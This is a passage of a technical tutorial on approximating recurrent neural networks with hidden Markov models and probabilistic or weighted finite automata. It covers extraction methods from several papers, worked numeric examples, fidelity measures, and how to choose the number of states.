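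Different runs then produce different states, partly because the numbering is arbitrary. Renaming the states doesn't change the likelihood, so "state 3" in one run may be "state 11" in the next. Suppose one run labels the toy recording 1112221122 and another labels it 2221112221. They agree at only one step out of ten, but after swapping the second run's labels they agree at nine. For 20 states, an assignment method such as the Hungarian algorithm finds the renaming that makes the runs agree at the most steps. The same problem can arise within a single run of the sampler if two states swap labels midway. Averaging over the draws would then mix the two states' means and give values that match neither state.

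Matching states across runs cannot remove real disagreement. For example, one run may divide the spaces between words into two states, while another divides the vowels. If both runs have nearly the same likelihood, there is no reason in the recording to prefer either. Keeping only the best-scoring run hides this disagreement, so the analyst should save several good runs, match their states, and note how often each state recurs before interpreting any state.

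## Learning a probabilistic automaton from the network instead

Most of a Gaussian HMM's parameters describe the shape of each cloud of hidden vectors, and its transitions ignore the symbol the network reads. A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) has no Gaussians and puts a symbol on every transition, so it suits a source network whose state changes depend strongly on the latest input. It also suits a classifier, such as a network that reads a film review and outputs "positive" or "negative". A classifier doesn't predict a next character, but its label can serve as a final state of the automaton. Standard software can then calculate the exact probability that the automaton reaches a given label from a given state.

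The Gaussian HMM is still the better choice when the clusters overlap, because its belief vector shows how uncertain each assignment is. Most of the automaton methods below assign each vector to exactly one cluster and lose that information.

### How HMMs, PFAs and WFAs are related

One notation covers all these models. For each symbol $x$, let $A_x$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and producing $x$. In an HMM this entry is $T_{ij} E_j(x)$. The two-state HMM from the first section, with symbols "a" and "b", becomes

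$$A_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.03 \\ 0.16 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.07 \\ 0.04 & 0.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row sums to one across the two matrices. Multiplying the belief vector after "a", (0.727, 0.273), by $A_a$ and adding the entries of the result gives 0.655, the same prediction as before.

A PFA can have any non-negative entries that satisfy this row condition, so the symbol may depend on the states at both ends of a transition. In an HMM, it depends only on the state the model moves to. An HMM can still produce every distribution over sequences that a PFA can. A PFA with $n$ states and $k$ symbols can be converted into an HMM that has a state for each pair of a symbol just produced and a PFA state just reached, with each HMM state always emitting the symbol in its pair. This HMM has up to $nk$ states, so the PFA may be easier to read.

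In a deterministic PFA, each state and symbol lead to only one next state, so the string determines the state. This makes it the easiest model to follow, but it can represent fewer distributions. In the two-state HMM, for example, the probability of another "a" is 0.655 after one "a", 0.703 after two and 0.721 after three, and it keeps rising towards 0.730 without repeating a value. A deterministic PFA with $n$ states can make at most $n$ different predictions, so it can only approximate these probabilities.

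A weighted finite automaton (WFA) allows any real numbers in its matrices, including negative ones. It assigns a string the value

$$f(x_1 \dots x_m) = \alpha\, A_{x_1} \cdots A_{x_m}\, \beta$$

where $\alpha$ holds the starting weights and $\beta$ the final weights. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, give an example with three states. Its starting weights (1, 2, 3) become (50, −14, 7) after the string "ba", and the final weights turn these into the value 21. None of these numbers is a probability. In return, WFAs can represent some distributions that no PFA with finitely many states can. RNNs are more expressive still, so in general an extracted automaton is an approximation.

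| Model | Entries of the matrices | Memory after a known string | Compared with an HMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic PFA | probabilities, one next state per symbol | one known state | fewer distributions |
| PFA | any probabilities that satisfy the row condition | belief vector | same distributions, sometimes with fewer states |
| WFA | any real numbers | weights, possibly negative | more distributions, and functions that are not distributions |

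### From hidden vectors to a prefix tree

In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) extracted PFAs from LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler kind of gated network) that classify sequences. They ran the network over its training inputs, grouped the hidden vectors with k-means, and replaced each vector with the label of its cluster. Each input became a trace, which is a string of cluster labels with a start marker in front and the input's class label at the end. If the PFA is meant to be a surrogate for the network, the class label should be the one the network outputs, but Dong and colleagues don't specify whether they used that label or the correct one.

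One of their film reviews has nine words after common words are removed. With two clusters, its trace is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The words "film", "rival" and "live" took the network to cluster 1, and the other six to cluster 0. The automaton's symbols are therefore clusters, not words. A transition labelled 0 means only that the hidden vector arrived in cluster 0, so the analyst has to go back to the recording to find out which words take it there.

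The next step is to arrange the traces in a frequency prefix tree. The tree has one node for every way a trace can begin, and each node counts the traces that begin that way. Dong and colleagues use an example with 100 traces over two clusters, a and b: 50 are aa, 20 ab, 10 aba, 10 b, 6 bba and 4 bbb.

| Node | Traces | Next is a | Next is b | Trace ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
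| a | 80 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| b | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ab | 30 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| bb | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

Since 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 traces begin with a, the probability of a at the root is 0.8. Of those 80, 50 continue with a second a, so the probability of a after the first a is 50/80 = 0.625.

This tree reproduces the recorded traces exactly, but it is large and gives no probability to any new trace. The algorithm therefore merges nodes that have similar futures. Two nodes $n$ and $n'$ can merge only if they end in the same cluster and if, for every continuation $\pi$,

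$$|P(\pi \mid n) - P(\pi \mid n')| < \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon \log F(n)}{F(n)}} + \sqrt{\frac{6\epsilon \log F(n')}{F(n')}}$$

Here $F(n)$ is the number of traces through node $n$, so the test becomes stricter as more traces pass through the nodes. The nodes aa and aba pass the test because both end in a and no trace continues past either.

Dong and colleagues illustrate a merge with the nodes ab and bb. The merged node pools the 40 visits to ab and bb, and it continues with a with probability 0.4, with b with probability 0.1, and ends with probability 0.5. They also add the 10 visits from bb to the ancestors of ab. This would raise the count of node a from 80 to 90 and lower the probability of a second a from 0.625 to 0.556, although no trace has changed. Keeping the counts on the edges of the tree avoids this distortion.

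Dong and colleagues set the constant $\epsilon$ to 64. With natural logarithms, this allows a difference of about 16 between ab and bb, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Even two nodes with 10,000 visits each would always pass. As printed, the test therefore merges nearly all nodes that end in the same cluster unless they have very large counts.

The smallest extracted automata are consistent with this. With two clusters, the automaton for every dataset had five states: a start state, one for each cluster and one for each class label. The state of such an automaton records only the current cluster. With ten clusters, the automaton for one set of film reviews had 1,505 states, or about 150 per cluster, so the merging must have left many histories separate in that case.

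The user chooses a target fidelity in advance. The procedure starts with two clusters, extracts an automaton, and measures how often it agrees with the network. If the agreement is below the target, the procedure adds a cluster and extracts a new automaton.

### What the fidelity scores measured

To classify a new input, Dong and colleagues run the network on it, convert the hidden vectors to a trace, and follow the trace through the automaton. They then calculate the probability of reaching each label from the last state. For the review above, the probabilities are 0.846 for "positive" and 0.154 for "negative". Fidelity is the share of test inputs for which the more probable label matches the network's.

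They compared their PFAs with an earlier method by Hou and Zhou, which turns each cluster into one state of a deterministic automaton and keeps only the most frequent transitions. They tested LSTMs and GRUs with 512 hidden units. The Tomita grammars are seven simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s, long used as a test in this field.

| Dataset | PFA | Deterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars (average) | 94% | 64% |
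| balanced parentheses | 85% | 55% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 89% | 64% |
| short IMDB reviews | 96% | 62% |

Their introduction reports an average gain on real sentiment data from below 60% to over 90%. The detailed results put the older method slightly higher, at 62% to 64%, but the improvement was still large for its time. Another existing method, which learns a deterministic automaton by querying the network, had fidelity about 3 percentage points higher than the PFAs on the artificial languages, but it did not finish on either set of reviews within the 400-second limit.

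These scores are weaker evidence about the automaton's transitions than they seem. The automaton receives the cluster of the last hidden vector, and the network computes its own label from that same vector. In a five-state automaton, the predicted label depends only on that cluster, so a table listing one label per cluster would score just as well. High fidelity in that case shows that the clusters separate positive from negative reviews. The automaton also cannot run on the text without the network, because it has no rule for turning words into clusters.

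Adding clusters sometimes reduced fidelity on IMDB. On balanced parentheses, the automaton shrank from 26 states with six clusters to 13 with ten. A procedure that stops at the first success may have succeeded by chance, so the analyst should confirm the fidelity on fresh inputs.

Dong and colleagues also used the PFAs to detect adversarial texts, which are texts altered slightly to change the network's label. They expected the two label probabilities to be closer for such texts. They scored the detector by the chance that it correctly ranks a random pair of ordinary and altered texts, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored about 0.85 on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.92 on IMDB with ten clusters, against 0.57 to 0.77 with two clusters. The scores had no clear relation to fidelity, so the surrogate that best matches the network's labels may not be the best for another purpose.

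### Splitting states by what happens next

The CrySSMEx algorithm defines states by what the network does next, rather than grouping hidden vectors by distance as k-means does. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici describe a version that starts with one state for the whole hidden space. It splits states whose output or next state is ambiguous, using hidden vectors labelled with what followed. It then merges states that the recorded data does not distinguish, and repeats both steps until no ambiguity remains.

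They applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicts the next word in sentences from a 30-word artificial language. The 200 test sentences had the form "boys that see girl like woman", with nouns in roles they never had in training. The network's top prediction was always grammatical. After one round of splitting, the machine had five states and showed that the network uses a simple strategy. After nearly every noun, it predicts "that", which the grammar always allows there.

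In this five-state machine, the word "that" led, apparently at random, to either a state predicting a singular verb or one predicting a plural verb. The next machine had seven states, with separate ones for singular and plural nouns. This removed the randomness after "that", which had come from the grouping rather than the network. The algorithm stopped after 38 rounds. Jacobsson and colleagues found the later machines more accurate but very hard to read, partly because many of their states were based on few observations.

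Ginn and colleagues split clusters in a similar way to build transducers, which are automata that write an output string while reading an input string. They keep the most common transition for each cluster and symbol. If several conflicting transitions each occur often enough, they train a classifier on the hidden vectors to divide the cluster. They also run the network on invented but plausible strings to cover transitions missing from the training data. Leaving out these strings lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on the word-inflection and pronunciation datasets they tested.

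Their transducers work well when the information needed comes early in the string. On Cebuano word inflection, the transducer got 86.5% of unseen words right, the same as one an expert wrote by hand, though it had 280 states and the expert's had 30. On Ingrian it got only 44%, while the expert's got 93%. Accuracy at predicting pronunciation from spelling ranged from 6% to 60%. In that task, a letter's sound often depends on the letters after it, as with the "c" in "cat" and "cent", but the network reads from left to right. All these figures measure accuracy on the task, not fidelity to the network.

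### Vocabularies of thousands of words

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built WFAs that read words directly. Each word $x$ has its own matrix $E_x$, whose row $i$ gives the probabilities of the next state when the network reads $x$ in state $i$. Each row of every $E_x$ sums to one, as in the input-output HMM of the previous section.

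Each state of the weighted finite automaton (WFA) is a cluster of the network's output distributions rather than its hidden vectors. A state for news headlines might mean "70% sport, 20% world news", so it has a meaning from the start. But clustering by output can discard information held in the hidden vector. For example, reading "not" may change the hidden vector before it changes the prediction. The WFA then stays in the same state, so "not" cannot affect how it processes the next word.

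The matrix entries come from counting transitions, but most words occur too rarely to give reliable counts. Wei and colleagues use Zipf's law (a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank) to estimate that the median word in a text of $N$ words with a vocabulary of $m$ occurs about $2N/(m \ln m)$ times. Their news dataset has 205,927 words and a vocabulary of 20,317, so the median word occurs about twice. With 40 states, two occurrences provide data for at most two of the 40 rows in that word's matrix.

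Filling the missing rows with zeros makes the weights vanish as soon as the automaton meets an unusual combination. Equal probabilities avoid this but ignore the word. Wei and colleagues instead borrow from other states in which the network did read the word, giving more weight to those with similar output distributions. With $C_x$ for the table of counts and $d(i,k)$ for the distance between the average outputs of states $i$ and $k$, a missing row becomes

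$$E_x[i,j] = \beta\, \frac{\sum_k e^{-d(i,k)}\, C_x[k,j]}{\sum_l \sum_k e^{-d(i,k)}\, C_x[k,l]} + (1-\beta)\,\delta_{ij}$$

The symbol $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so the last term adds $1 - \beta$ to the probability of staying in the same state. In their example, the counts for a word are (1, 3, 0) from state 1, (1, 1, 0) from state 2 and nothing from state 3. If state 1 has twice the weight of state 2, the weighted counts are (3, 7, 0), which normalize to (0.3, 0.7, 0). With $\beta = 0.5$, the missing row for state 3 is (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

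They compared the WFAs with LSTMs on news headlines from seven topics and on Wikipedia comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The table gives the share of test texts for which the WFA and the LSTM gave the same label.

| Method | News | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| missing rows filled with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| equal probabilities | 60% | 86% |
| borrowed from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| with extra probability of staying in the same state | 82% | 92% |
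| with added variants of the training texts | 84% | 94% |

Since these WFAs run on the text alone, 84% agreement is stronger evidence about the transitions than a similar score from Dong and colleagues' method would be. The improvement from 26% to 80% shows how much the results depend on the rule for filling gaps. In a matrix for a rare word, most entries come from that rule rather than from the network, so the analyst should mark which rows come from observations.

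The analyst also adds the extra probability of staying in the same state, replacing each matrix $E_x$ with $\alpha I + (1-\alpha)E_x$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. This lets earlier words keep some influence. For the headlines, Wei and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives a word read five steps ago about 1% of the influence of the latest word. The change improved the agreement on labels but made the predicted probabilities match the network's less well.

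The word matrices did help find weaknesses in the network. "Exercise" and "sports" have similar meanings, but their matrices differ. The network labelled "exercise helps her age swimmingly" as health with probability 98.9%. Replacing "exercise" with "sports" changed the label to sport, with probability 92.7%. In a larger test on headlines, replacing one influential word with a near-synonym changed the network's answer to a wrong one 17% of the time. Choosing near-synonyms whose matrices differed raised this to 34%, so the matrices contain some information about how the network responds to words.

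A network that reads measurements instead of words has an infinite alphabet, so an automaton learned from it cannot have one matrix per symbol. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle label the transitions with intervals. The analyst divides the possible inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The algorithm builds a prefix tree with at most one branch per class at each node, and widens a branch's interval to include each new value. If four sequences start with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, they share one branch with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. The algorithm also records the range of hidden vectors seen at each node, and merges nodes whose ranges have similar centres and whose accept-or-reject decisions match.

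Slimi and colleagues tested this on the Tomita grammars and on versions of them that use real numbers, such as sequences that never have three negative numbers in a row. The automata had one to four states and 100% fidelity in all 14 cases. But the new languages depend only on whether each number is negative, and the classes separate negative from non-negative numbers, so the problem is much like the original two-symbol one. The method doesn't use probabilities, and the tests include no real-world data.

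### Learning from the network's outputs

Another group of methods doesn't need clusters. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L\*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through queries about strings. The adapted version keeps a table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each continuation. Each entry is the network's probability for the last symbol of the combined string. Beginnings with matching rows share a state.

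The algorithm adds a row when a beginning matches none of the existing ones. If two beginnings match but lead to different predictions after the same next symbol, it adds a column that separates them. Once the table is consistent, it builds a deterministic PFA and compares it with the network on sampled strings, because it can't check all strings. If they disagree on a string, the algorithm adds all beginnings of that string to the table and continues.

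A network can produce infinitely many different predictions, so the rows only have to match within a tolerance. In the two-state HMM, with a tolerance of 0.05, the prediction after "aa" (0.703) matches those after "a" (0.655) and "aaa" (0.721), but those two don't match each other. The string "aa" could therefore share a state with either "a" or "aaa". Weiss and colleagues require all members of a state to match each other, which limits the error but leaves the border between states partly arbitrary.

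Their PFAs often predicted better than WFAs extracted from the same networks by the spectral method described next. When Dong and colleagues tried the query method on film reviews, it could not handle the large vocabulary. The query method, like Vahed and Omlin's method in the first section, does not use the hidden vectors, so the states it produces are not evidence of how the network is organised internally.

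Spectral learning finds a WFA by linear algebra. It uses the Hankel matrix, whose entry for beginning $u$ and continuation $v$ is the value of the whole string $uv$. As *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) explains, this matrix has finite rank exactly when some WFA computes the function. The rank is also the smallest number of states that such a WFA can have. For the two-state HMM, let the value of a string be the probability that a sequence starts with it. Part of the Hankel matrix is then

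| | empty | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| a | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.2532 |
| aa | 0.36 | 0.2532 | 0.1826 |

The last row equals 0.96 times the middle row minus 0.168 times the top row, so two rows are enough. Using those two rows as states gives a WFA that starts with weights (1, 0), has final weights (1, 0.55), and reads "a" with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.168 & 0.96 \end{pmatrix}$$

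After "aa" its weights are (−0.168, 0.96), and its value is −0.168 + 0.96 × 0.55 = 0.36, which is correct. It computes the same probabilities as the HMM, but we can't read its weights as the chances of being in two situations, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to interpret the states.

With a real network, the analyst fills in a finite part of the matrix and uses a singular value decomposition to approximate it with a low-rank matrix. Weiss and colleagues warn that small errors can then give some strings negative values. The model's predictive log-likelihood is undefined on those strings.

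Okudono and colleagues combine queries with the hidden vectors. They build a WFA from a table like that of Weiss and colleagues, except that they add no new state for a row that is approximately a linear combination of existing rows. To find strings on which the WFA and the network disagree, they use regression to learn a map from the network's hidden vectors to the WFA's weights. They use this map to guide the search towards strings likely to reveal a disagreement and away from regions it has already covered.

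They tested it mainly on RNNs trained to imitate randomly generated WFAs. The extracted WFAs matched these networks closely and ran about 1,300 times faster. No WFA can fully represent a weighted version of balanced parentheses, but the extracted WFAs approximated a network trained on this language up to a limited depth of nesting. The regression uses the hidden space only to choose test strings, so a close match between a WFA and the network does not show that the network's hidden vectors are organised like the WFA's states.

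### Fixing the states and fitting the probabilities

An analyst who already has a set of states can keep them and fit only the probabilities. In *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021) start from a deterministic automaton without weights and choose the probabilities that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the network. This divergence is the average, over strings that the network generates, of the logarithm of the ratio between the network's probability for the string and the automaton's. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

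In the simplest case, the solution is to run the network and the automaton together on text the network generates, and give each automaton state the average of the network's predictions over all visits to it. The previous section recommended the same rule for an HMM. Suresh and colleagues also handle automata that fall back to a shorter history when a state has no transition for the next word, but these need an iterative calculation.

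They applied the method to an LSTM trained on 132 million words of broadcast news. The automaton's states encoded at most the previous two words. The table gives their perplexities as predictive log-likelihoods per word.

| Model | Perplexity | Nats per word |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 60.5 | −4.10 |
| automaton fitted to the LSTM | 140.8 | −4.95 |
| automaton with the same states, trained on the text | 144.4 | −4.97 |
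| best possible probabilities for these states | 121.1 | −4.80 |

Suresh and colleagues found the automaton's best possible result by fitting its probabilities to the test text. It still trailed the LSTM by 0.69 nats per word, compared with 0.85 originally, so most of the loss came from the choice of states. When they gave the automaton a much larger set of two-word histories, taken from the test text, and fitted its probabilities to the LSTM, its perplexity fell to 81.

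## Measuring fidelity and choosing the number of states

Suresh and colleagues approximated an LSTM trained on broadcast news with an automaton, and far more of the error came from the choice of states than from the probabilities. The number of states therefore deserves as much care as the fit. To choose it, an analyst needs to measure how closely the surrogate matches the source network. The best-known scores for an HMM fitted to hidden vectors, from 2016, do not measure this.

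### Five measures

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| predictive log-likelihood | average log probability of the symbol that actually came next | whether the surrogate shares the network's errors |
| top-symbol agreement | share of steps at which both models rank the same symbol first | every other probability |
| divergence | average difference between the two next-symbol distributions | rare failures, which the average hides |
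| variance explained | share of the hidden vectors' variance that the state means account for | whether the output depends on that variance |
| error over long sequences | any measure of prediction, tracked by position or with the surrogate running alone | whether the states or the transitions are at fault |

Suppose a network gives three symbols the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Surrogate A gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and surrogate B gives (0.44, 0.46, 0.10). A ranks the same symbol first as the network and B does not, so A has the better agreement, although B's probabilities are much closer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence ranks them the other way. For a single step, with $p$ for the network's probabilities and $q$ for the surrogate's, it is

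$$D = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This gives 0.61 nats for A and 0.008 for B. Agreement is still a sensible measure for a classifier whose users see only the label.

The divergence is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a symbol that has nonzero probability under the network. The Hellinger distance, $\sqrt{1 - \sum_x \sqrt{p(x)q(x)}}$, lies between 0 and 1. It is 0.34 for A and 0.045 for B. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) plots top-symbol accuracy and Hellinger distance at each position in a sequence to compare language models and fitted HMMs with the true HMM that generated the data. An analyst can use the same layout for a surrogate, with the source network in place of the true HMM.

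The network's log-likelihood minus the surrogate's estimates the divergence per symbol when the network generated the text. On human text, the difference can be negative, as with the surrogate in the first section that predicted better than its network. Computing the divergence's full sum over possible next symbols at every step avoids this problem and is less noisy than using only the symbol that came next.

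Suresh and colleagues similarly got a better fit when they used samples from their LSTM only to choose the states and took the probabilities from the LSTM itself. This model reached a perplexity of 143.9, compared with 151.8 for an ordinary word model trained on 32 million sentences sampled from the LSTM.

A divergence is easier to interpret when compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is a one-state surrogate, which always predicts the network's average output. If its divergence is $D_1$ and the $k$-state surrogate's divergence is $D_k$, then $1 - D_k/D_1$ is the share of the network's context-dependent behaviour that the states capture.

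Suresh and colleagues also prove that, for a deterministic automaton, the divergence over whole strings is a sum over states, with each state contributing its expected number of visits times the average divergence during those visits. For an HMM, the analyst can get a similar breakdown by assigning each step to its most probable state. If the overall divergence is 0.30 nats per character, and one state covers 5% of the steps with an average divergence of 3 nats, that state accounts for half the total.

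Rare failures can still have little effect on the average divergence. For example, at one character in 200, the network might give a closing quotation mark a probability of 0.5, while the surrogate gives it 0.01 because its state no longer records that a quotation is open. The divergence is 1.6 nats at those steps but adds only 0.008 to the average. The analyst should therefore score such steps separately.

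Small errors also add up along a sequence. A divergence of 0.05 nats per character adds up to 10 nats over 200 characters, so the surrogate typically assigns a passage written by the network about 1/22,000 of the probability that the network assigns it.

The fourth measure ignores predictions altogether. With $\mu_{s_t}$ for the mean of the state assigned to step $t$ and $\bar h$ for the average of all the hidden vectors, the variance explained is

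$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \mu_{s_t} \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

### The 2016 scores

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez reported predictive log-likelihood on validation text. The table gives their scores, with perplexity, the exponential of the negative score, in brackets. A perplexity of 10 means that the next character is as hard to predict as a choice among 10 equally likely ones.

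| Model | Shakespeare | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| 20-state HMM fitted to LSTM vectors | −2.74 (15.5) | −2.58 (13.2) |
| 10-state HMM trained on the text | −2.69 (14.7) | −2.43 (11.4) |
| 20-state HMM trained on the text | −2.50 (12.2) | −2.28 (9.8) |
| LSTM with 5 dimensions | −2.41 (11.1) | −2.22 (9.2) |
| LSTM with 20 dimensions | −2.03 (7.6) | −1.72 (5.6) |

The HMM fitted to the LSTM came last on both texts, behind even an HMM that had half as many states and was not trained on hidden vectors. Krakovna found this "somewhat surprising". There is no score for such an HMM on the study's third text, the Linux source code.

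These scores do not show how faithful the surrogate was to its source LSTM. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez did not measure the agreement between the two, and the source LSTM's score is missing. The source LSTM had two layers, whereas the LSTMs in the table have one. On the Penn Treebank it apparently had 100 dimensions, and by Krakovna's formula even a single layer of that size has about 90,000 parameters, against 5,260 for the 20-dimensional LSTM. The source LSTM probably scored better than −1.72. If so, the surrogate scored more than 0.86 nats per character worse than its source.

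The comparison between the HMMs was also less even than their equal parameter counts suggest. The 1,300 parameters listed for each 20-state HMM on Shakespeare include only the emission matrix (20 states times 65 characters) and leave out the fitted model's Gaussians, as on the Penn Treebank.

Krakovna attributed the fall in the fitted HMM's predictive log-likelihood to overfitting, but the scores don't show the usual sign of overfitting, which is a worse result on new data than on training data. The HMM scored −2.75 on the Shakespeare training text and −2.74 on the validation text, and −2.58 on both parts of the Penn Treebank. These scores suggest that it predicted characters poorly because its states were fitted to describe the hidden-state vectors rather than to predict characters.

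### How a good fit can miss the output

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the hidden vector have coordinates $u$ and $v$. The values of $u$ form two clumps, around −10 and +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The values of $v$ form two clumps, around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each coordinate switches between its clumps at random, independently of the other, so the transitions favour neither coordinate. The network's output depends only on $v$. It predicts "a" with probability 0.9 when $v$ is near +1 and 0.1 when $v$ is near −1.

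An HMM with two states can separate the clumps of only one coordinate. Separating the clumps of $u$ reduces the variance of $u$ within each state from 101 to 1. This raises the average log density by ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats, minus ln 2 = 0.69 nats for the uncertainty about the state. Separating the clumps of $v$ instead reduces the variance of $v$ within each state from 1.04 to 0.04, which raises the average log density by ½ ln 26 = 1.63 nats, minus the same 0.69.

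| States separate | Variance explained | Gain in log-likelihood of the vectors | Divergence from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| the clumps of $u$ | 98% | 1.61 | 0.37 |
| the clumps of $v$ | 1% | 0.94 | 0 |

The fit therefore selects $u$. The two resulting states explain 98% of the variance, but the average probability of "a" is 0.5 in both, so the surrogate matches the network no better than a single state would. The other choice explains only 1% of the variance but reproduces the output exactly.

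Rescaling both coordinates to the same variance does not help. If each state has its own variances, the gain depends only on the ratio of the variances before and after the split, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Letting each state emit the next character along with the vector adds 0.37 nats to the gain from separating $v$, for a total of 1.30, which is still less than 1.61. The analyst would have to give the character term about twice its normal weight to reverse the choice. With 100-dimensional vectors, the weight would have to be larger still because the densities matter more.

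A four-state fit would separate all four combinations, solving the problem. But five such two-way divisions have 32 combinations, more than 20 states can separate. A real LSTM could contain many divisions of this kind. With 50 characters and 100 dimensions, at least 51 independent directions in the last layer's hidden vector don't immediately affect the predictions, though some may affect later ones through the recurrence.

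This mechanism would explain why Krakovna's scores fell on both training and validation text, if the initial k-means clusters were more useful for prediction than the states that replaced them. One could test this by removing the hidden-state directions that the output layer doesn't use and refitting the HMM. If the scores no longer fell, those directions would be the likely cause.

States can also be useful when they are built from components that explain little of the variance. Guan kept only three principal components of the classifiers' weights, which explained about 11% of the variance, and the resulting states still helped predict how well a classifier would do on data from another period. Variance explained is thus a poor guide to fidelity, whether it is high or low.

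### Choosing the number of states

Krakovna reports only a 20-state fitted HMM, so readers can't tell whether another number of states would have worked better. An analyst should fit HMMs with a range of sizes and compare them using one of four common methods.

The most direct way to choose the number of states is to score models of each size on held-out text. The choice of measure matters because the likelihood of the hidden vectors, the likelihood of the characters and the divergence from the network may each be best at a different size. The divergence is what matters for explaining a network. The final score should come from text that wasn't used to choose the size.

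The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) needs no held-out text. It charges for every parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = p \ln N - 2 \ln L$$

Here $p$ is the number of free parameters, $N$ the number of observations and $L$ the likelihood, and lower values are better. With long recordings, the penalty for extra parameters is too small to matter. Going from 20 to 21 states with full covariances in 100 dimensions adds about 5,200 parameters. For a million vectors, the extra state lowers BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 0.036 nats per vector. Clusters of real hidden vectors are not exactly Gaussian, so another state nearly always improves the fit slightly, and BIC can keep favoring more states long after they have stopped helping anyone understand the network.

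The third approach is to fit each size from several random seeds, match the states as described earlier, and prefer sizes at which the runs agree. Some agreement arises by chance, since the best matching of two unrelated assignments to two equally common states always agrees on at least half the steps. Runs can also agree on states that are irrelevant, as in the example above, where every good run would separate the clumps of $u$.

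Finally, the analyst can set a fidelity target in advance and choose the smallest surrogate that reaches it, as Dong and colleagues did with their automata. Of the four methods, this is the easiest to defend when the purpose is explanation, because readers know how much error they have to accept. A reasonable target might be to capture 80% of the difference between the one-state surrogate and the network.

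Guan's study combines the first two methods. Guan trained classifiers on 35 successive periods of Reddit posts, labelled by type of misinformation, and on 56 periods of Yelp reviews, using ten random seeds for each period. For each number of states, Guan fitted an HMM to nine seeds and scored it on the tenth. BIC was lowest at 11 states for Reddit and 16 for Yelp. The held-out score levelled off at 10 or 11 states for Reddit but was still rising slightly beyond 16 for Yelp.

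The chosen number of states needs checking, since the most probable path through the 16-state Yelp model never visited one of the states. The held-out test was fairly weak because the tenth seed's classifiers learned from the same periods of data as the other nine. A high score therefore shows that the states do not depend on the random seed, but not that they would suit new data. Guan estimated the final Reddit model's 76 free parameters from only 35 vectors of three numbers each.

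Guan then compared the states with blocks of equal length that ignored the classifiers. On an accuracy score that gives every class equal weight, a classifier scored 0.109 higher on other periods in its own state than on periods in other states. With equal blocks, the advantage was 0.104. For Yelp, the advantage was 0.018 with the states and 0.017 with equal blocks. The differences were statistically significant, but nearly all of the benefit came from dividing time into that many consecutive pieces, wherever the borders fell. A similar baseline for a recurrent network would group its steps by the latest character, using as many groups as the surrogate has states.

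### Thousands of states

More states usually bring a surrogate closer to its source. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* that in a model with $k$ states, the past can carry at most $\ln k$ nats of information about the future. This is because the past affects the future only through the current state, which has an entropy of at most $\ln k$. The limit holds however the model computes its belief vector, so it also applies to a surrogate that computes it from the network's hidden vectors.

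The hidden state of a 20-state HMM can hold at most 3.0 nats of information, and doubling the number of states adds 0.69 nats. An HMM needs 2 × 2 × 70 = 280 states to track whether the text is inside a quotation, whether it is inside a bracket, and the current position in a 70-character line. An LSTM can store these in three coordinates.

HMMs trained directly on text also tend to improve with more states. *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models* (2020) reports a perplexity of 125.0 per word on the Penn Treebank for a very large HMM, against 284.6 for an earlier one with 900 states. (These figures are not comparable with the per-character perplexities above.) Performance kept improving up to 65,536 states, with shrinking gains, but LSTMs were still better. *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (2022) reduced the computation such models need by factoring their transition matrices, and also found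 that perplexity tended to fall with more states.

The largest surrogates now approximate transformer language models, which use the preceding text at each step instead of carrying one hidden vector. Researchers distil an HMM from such a model by training it on a large amount of text sampled from the model, usually to control the model's output. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) uses an HMM to estimate, for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), how likely the finished text is to meet a requirement such as containing a given phrase, then multiplies the language model's probabilities by these estimates. *Norm-Q* (2025) applies the same method to a smaller model and studies how to compress the HMM. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) uses much smaller HMMs to generate plans of action.

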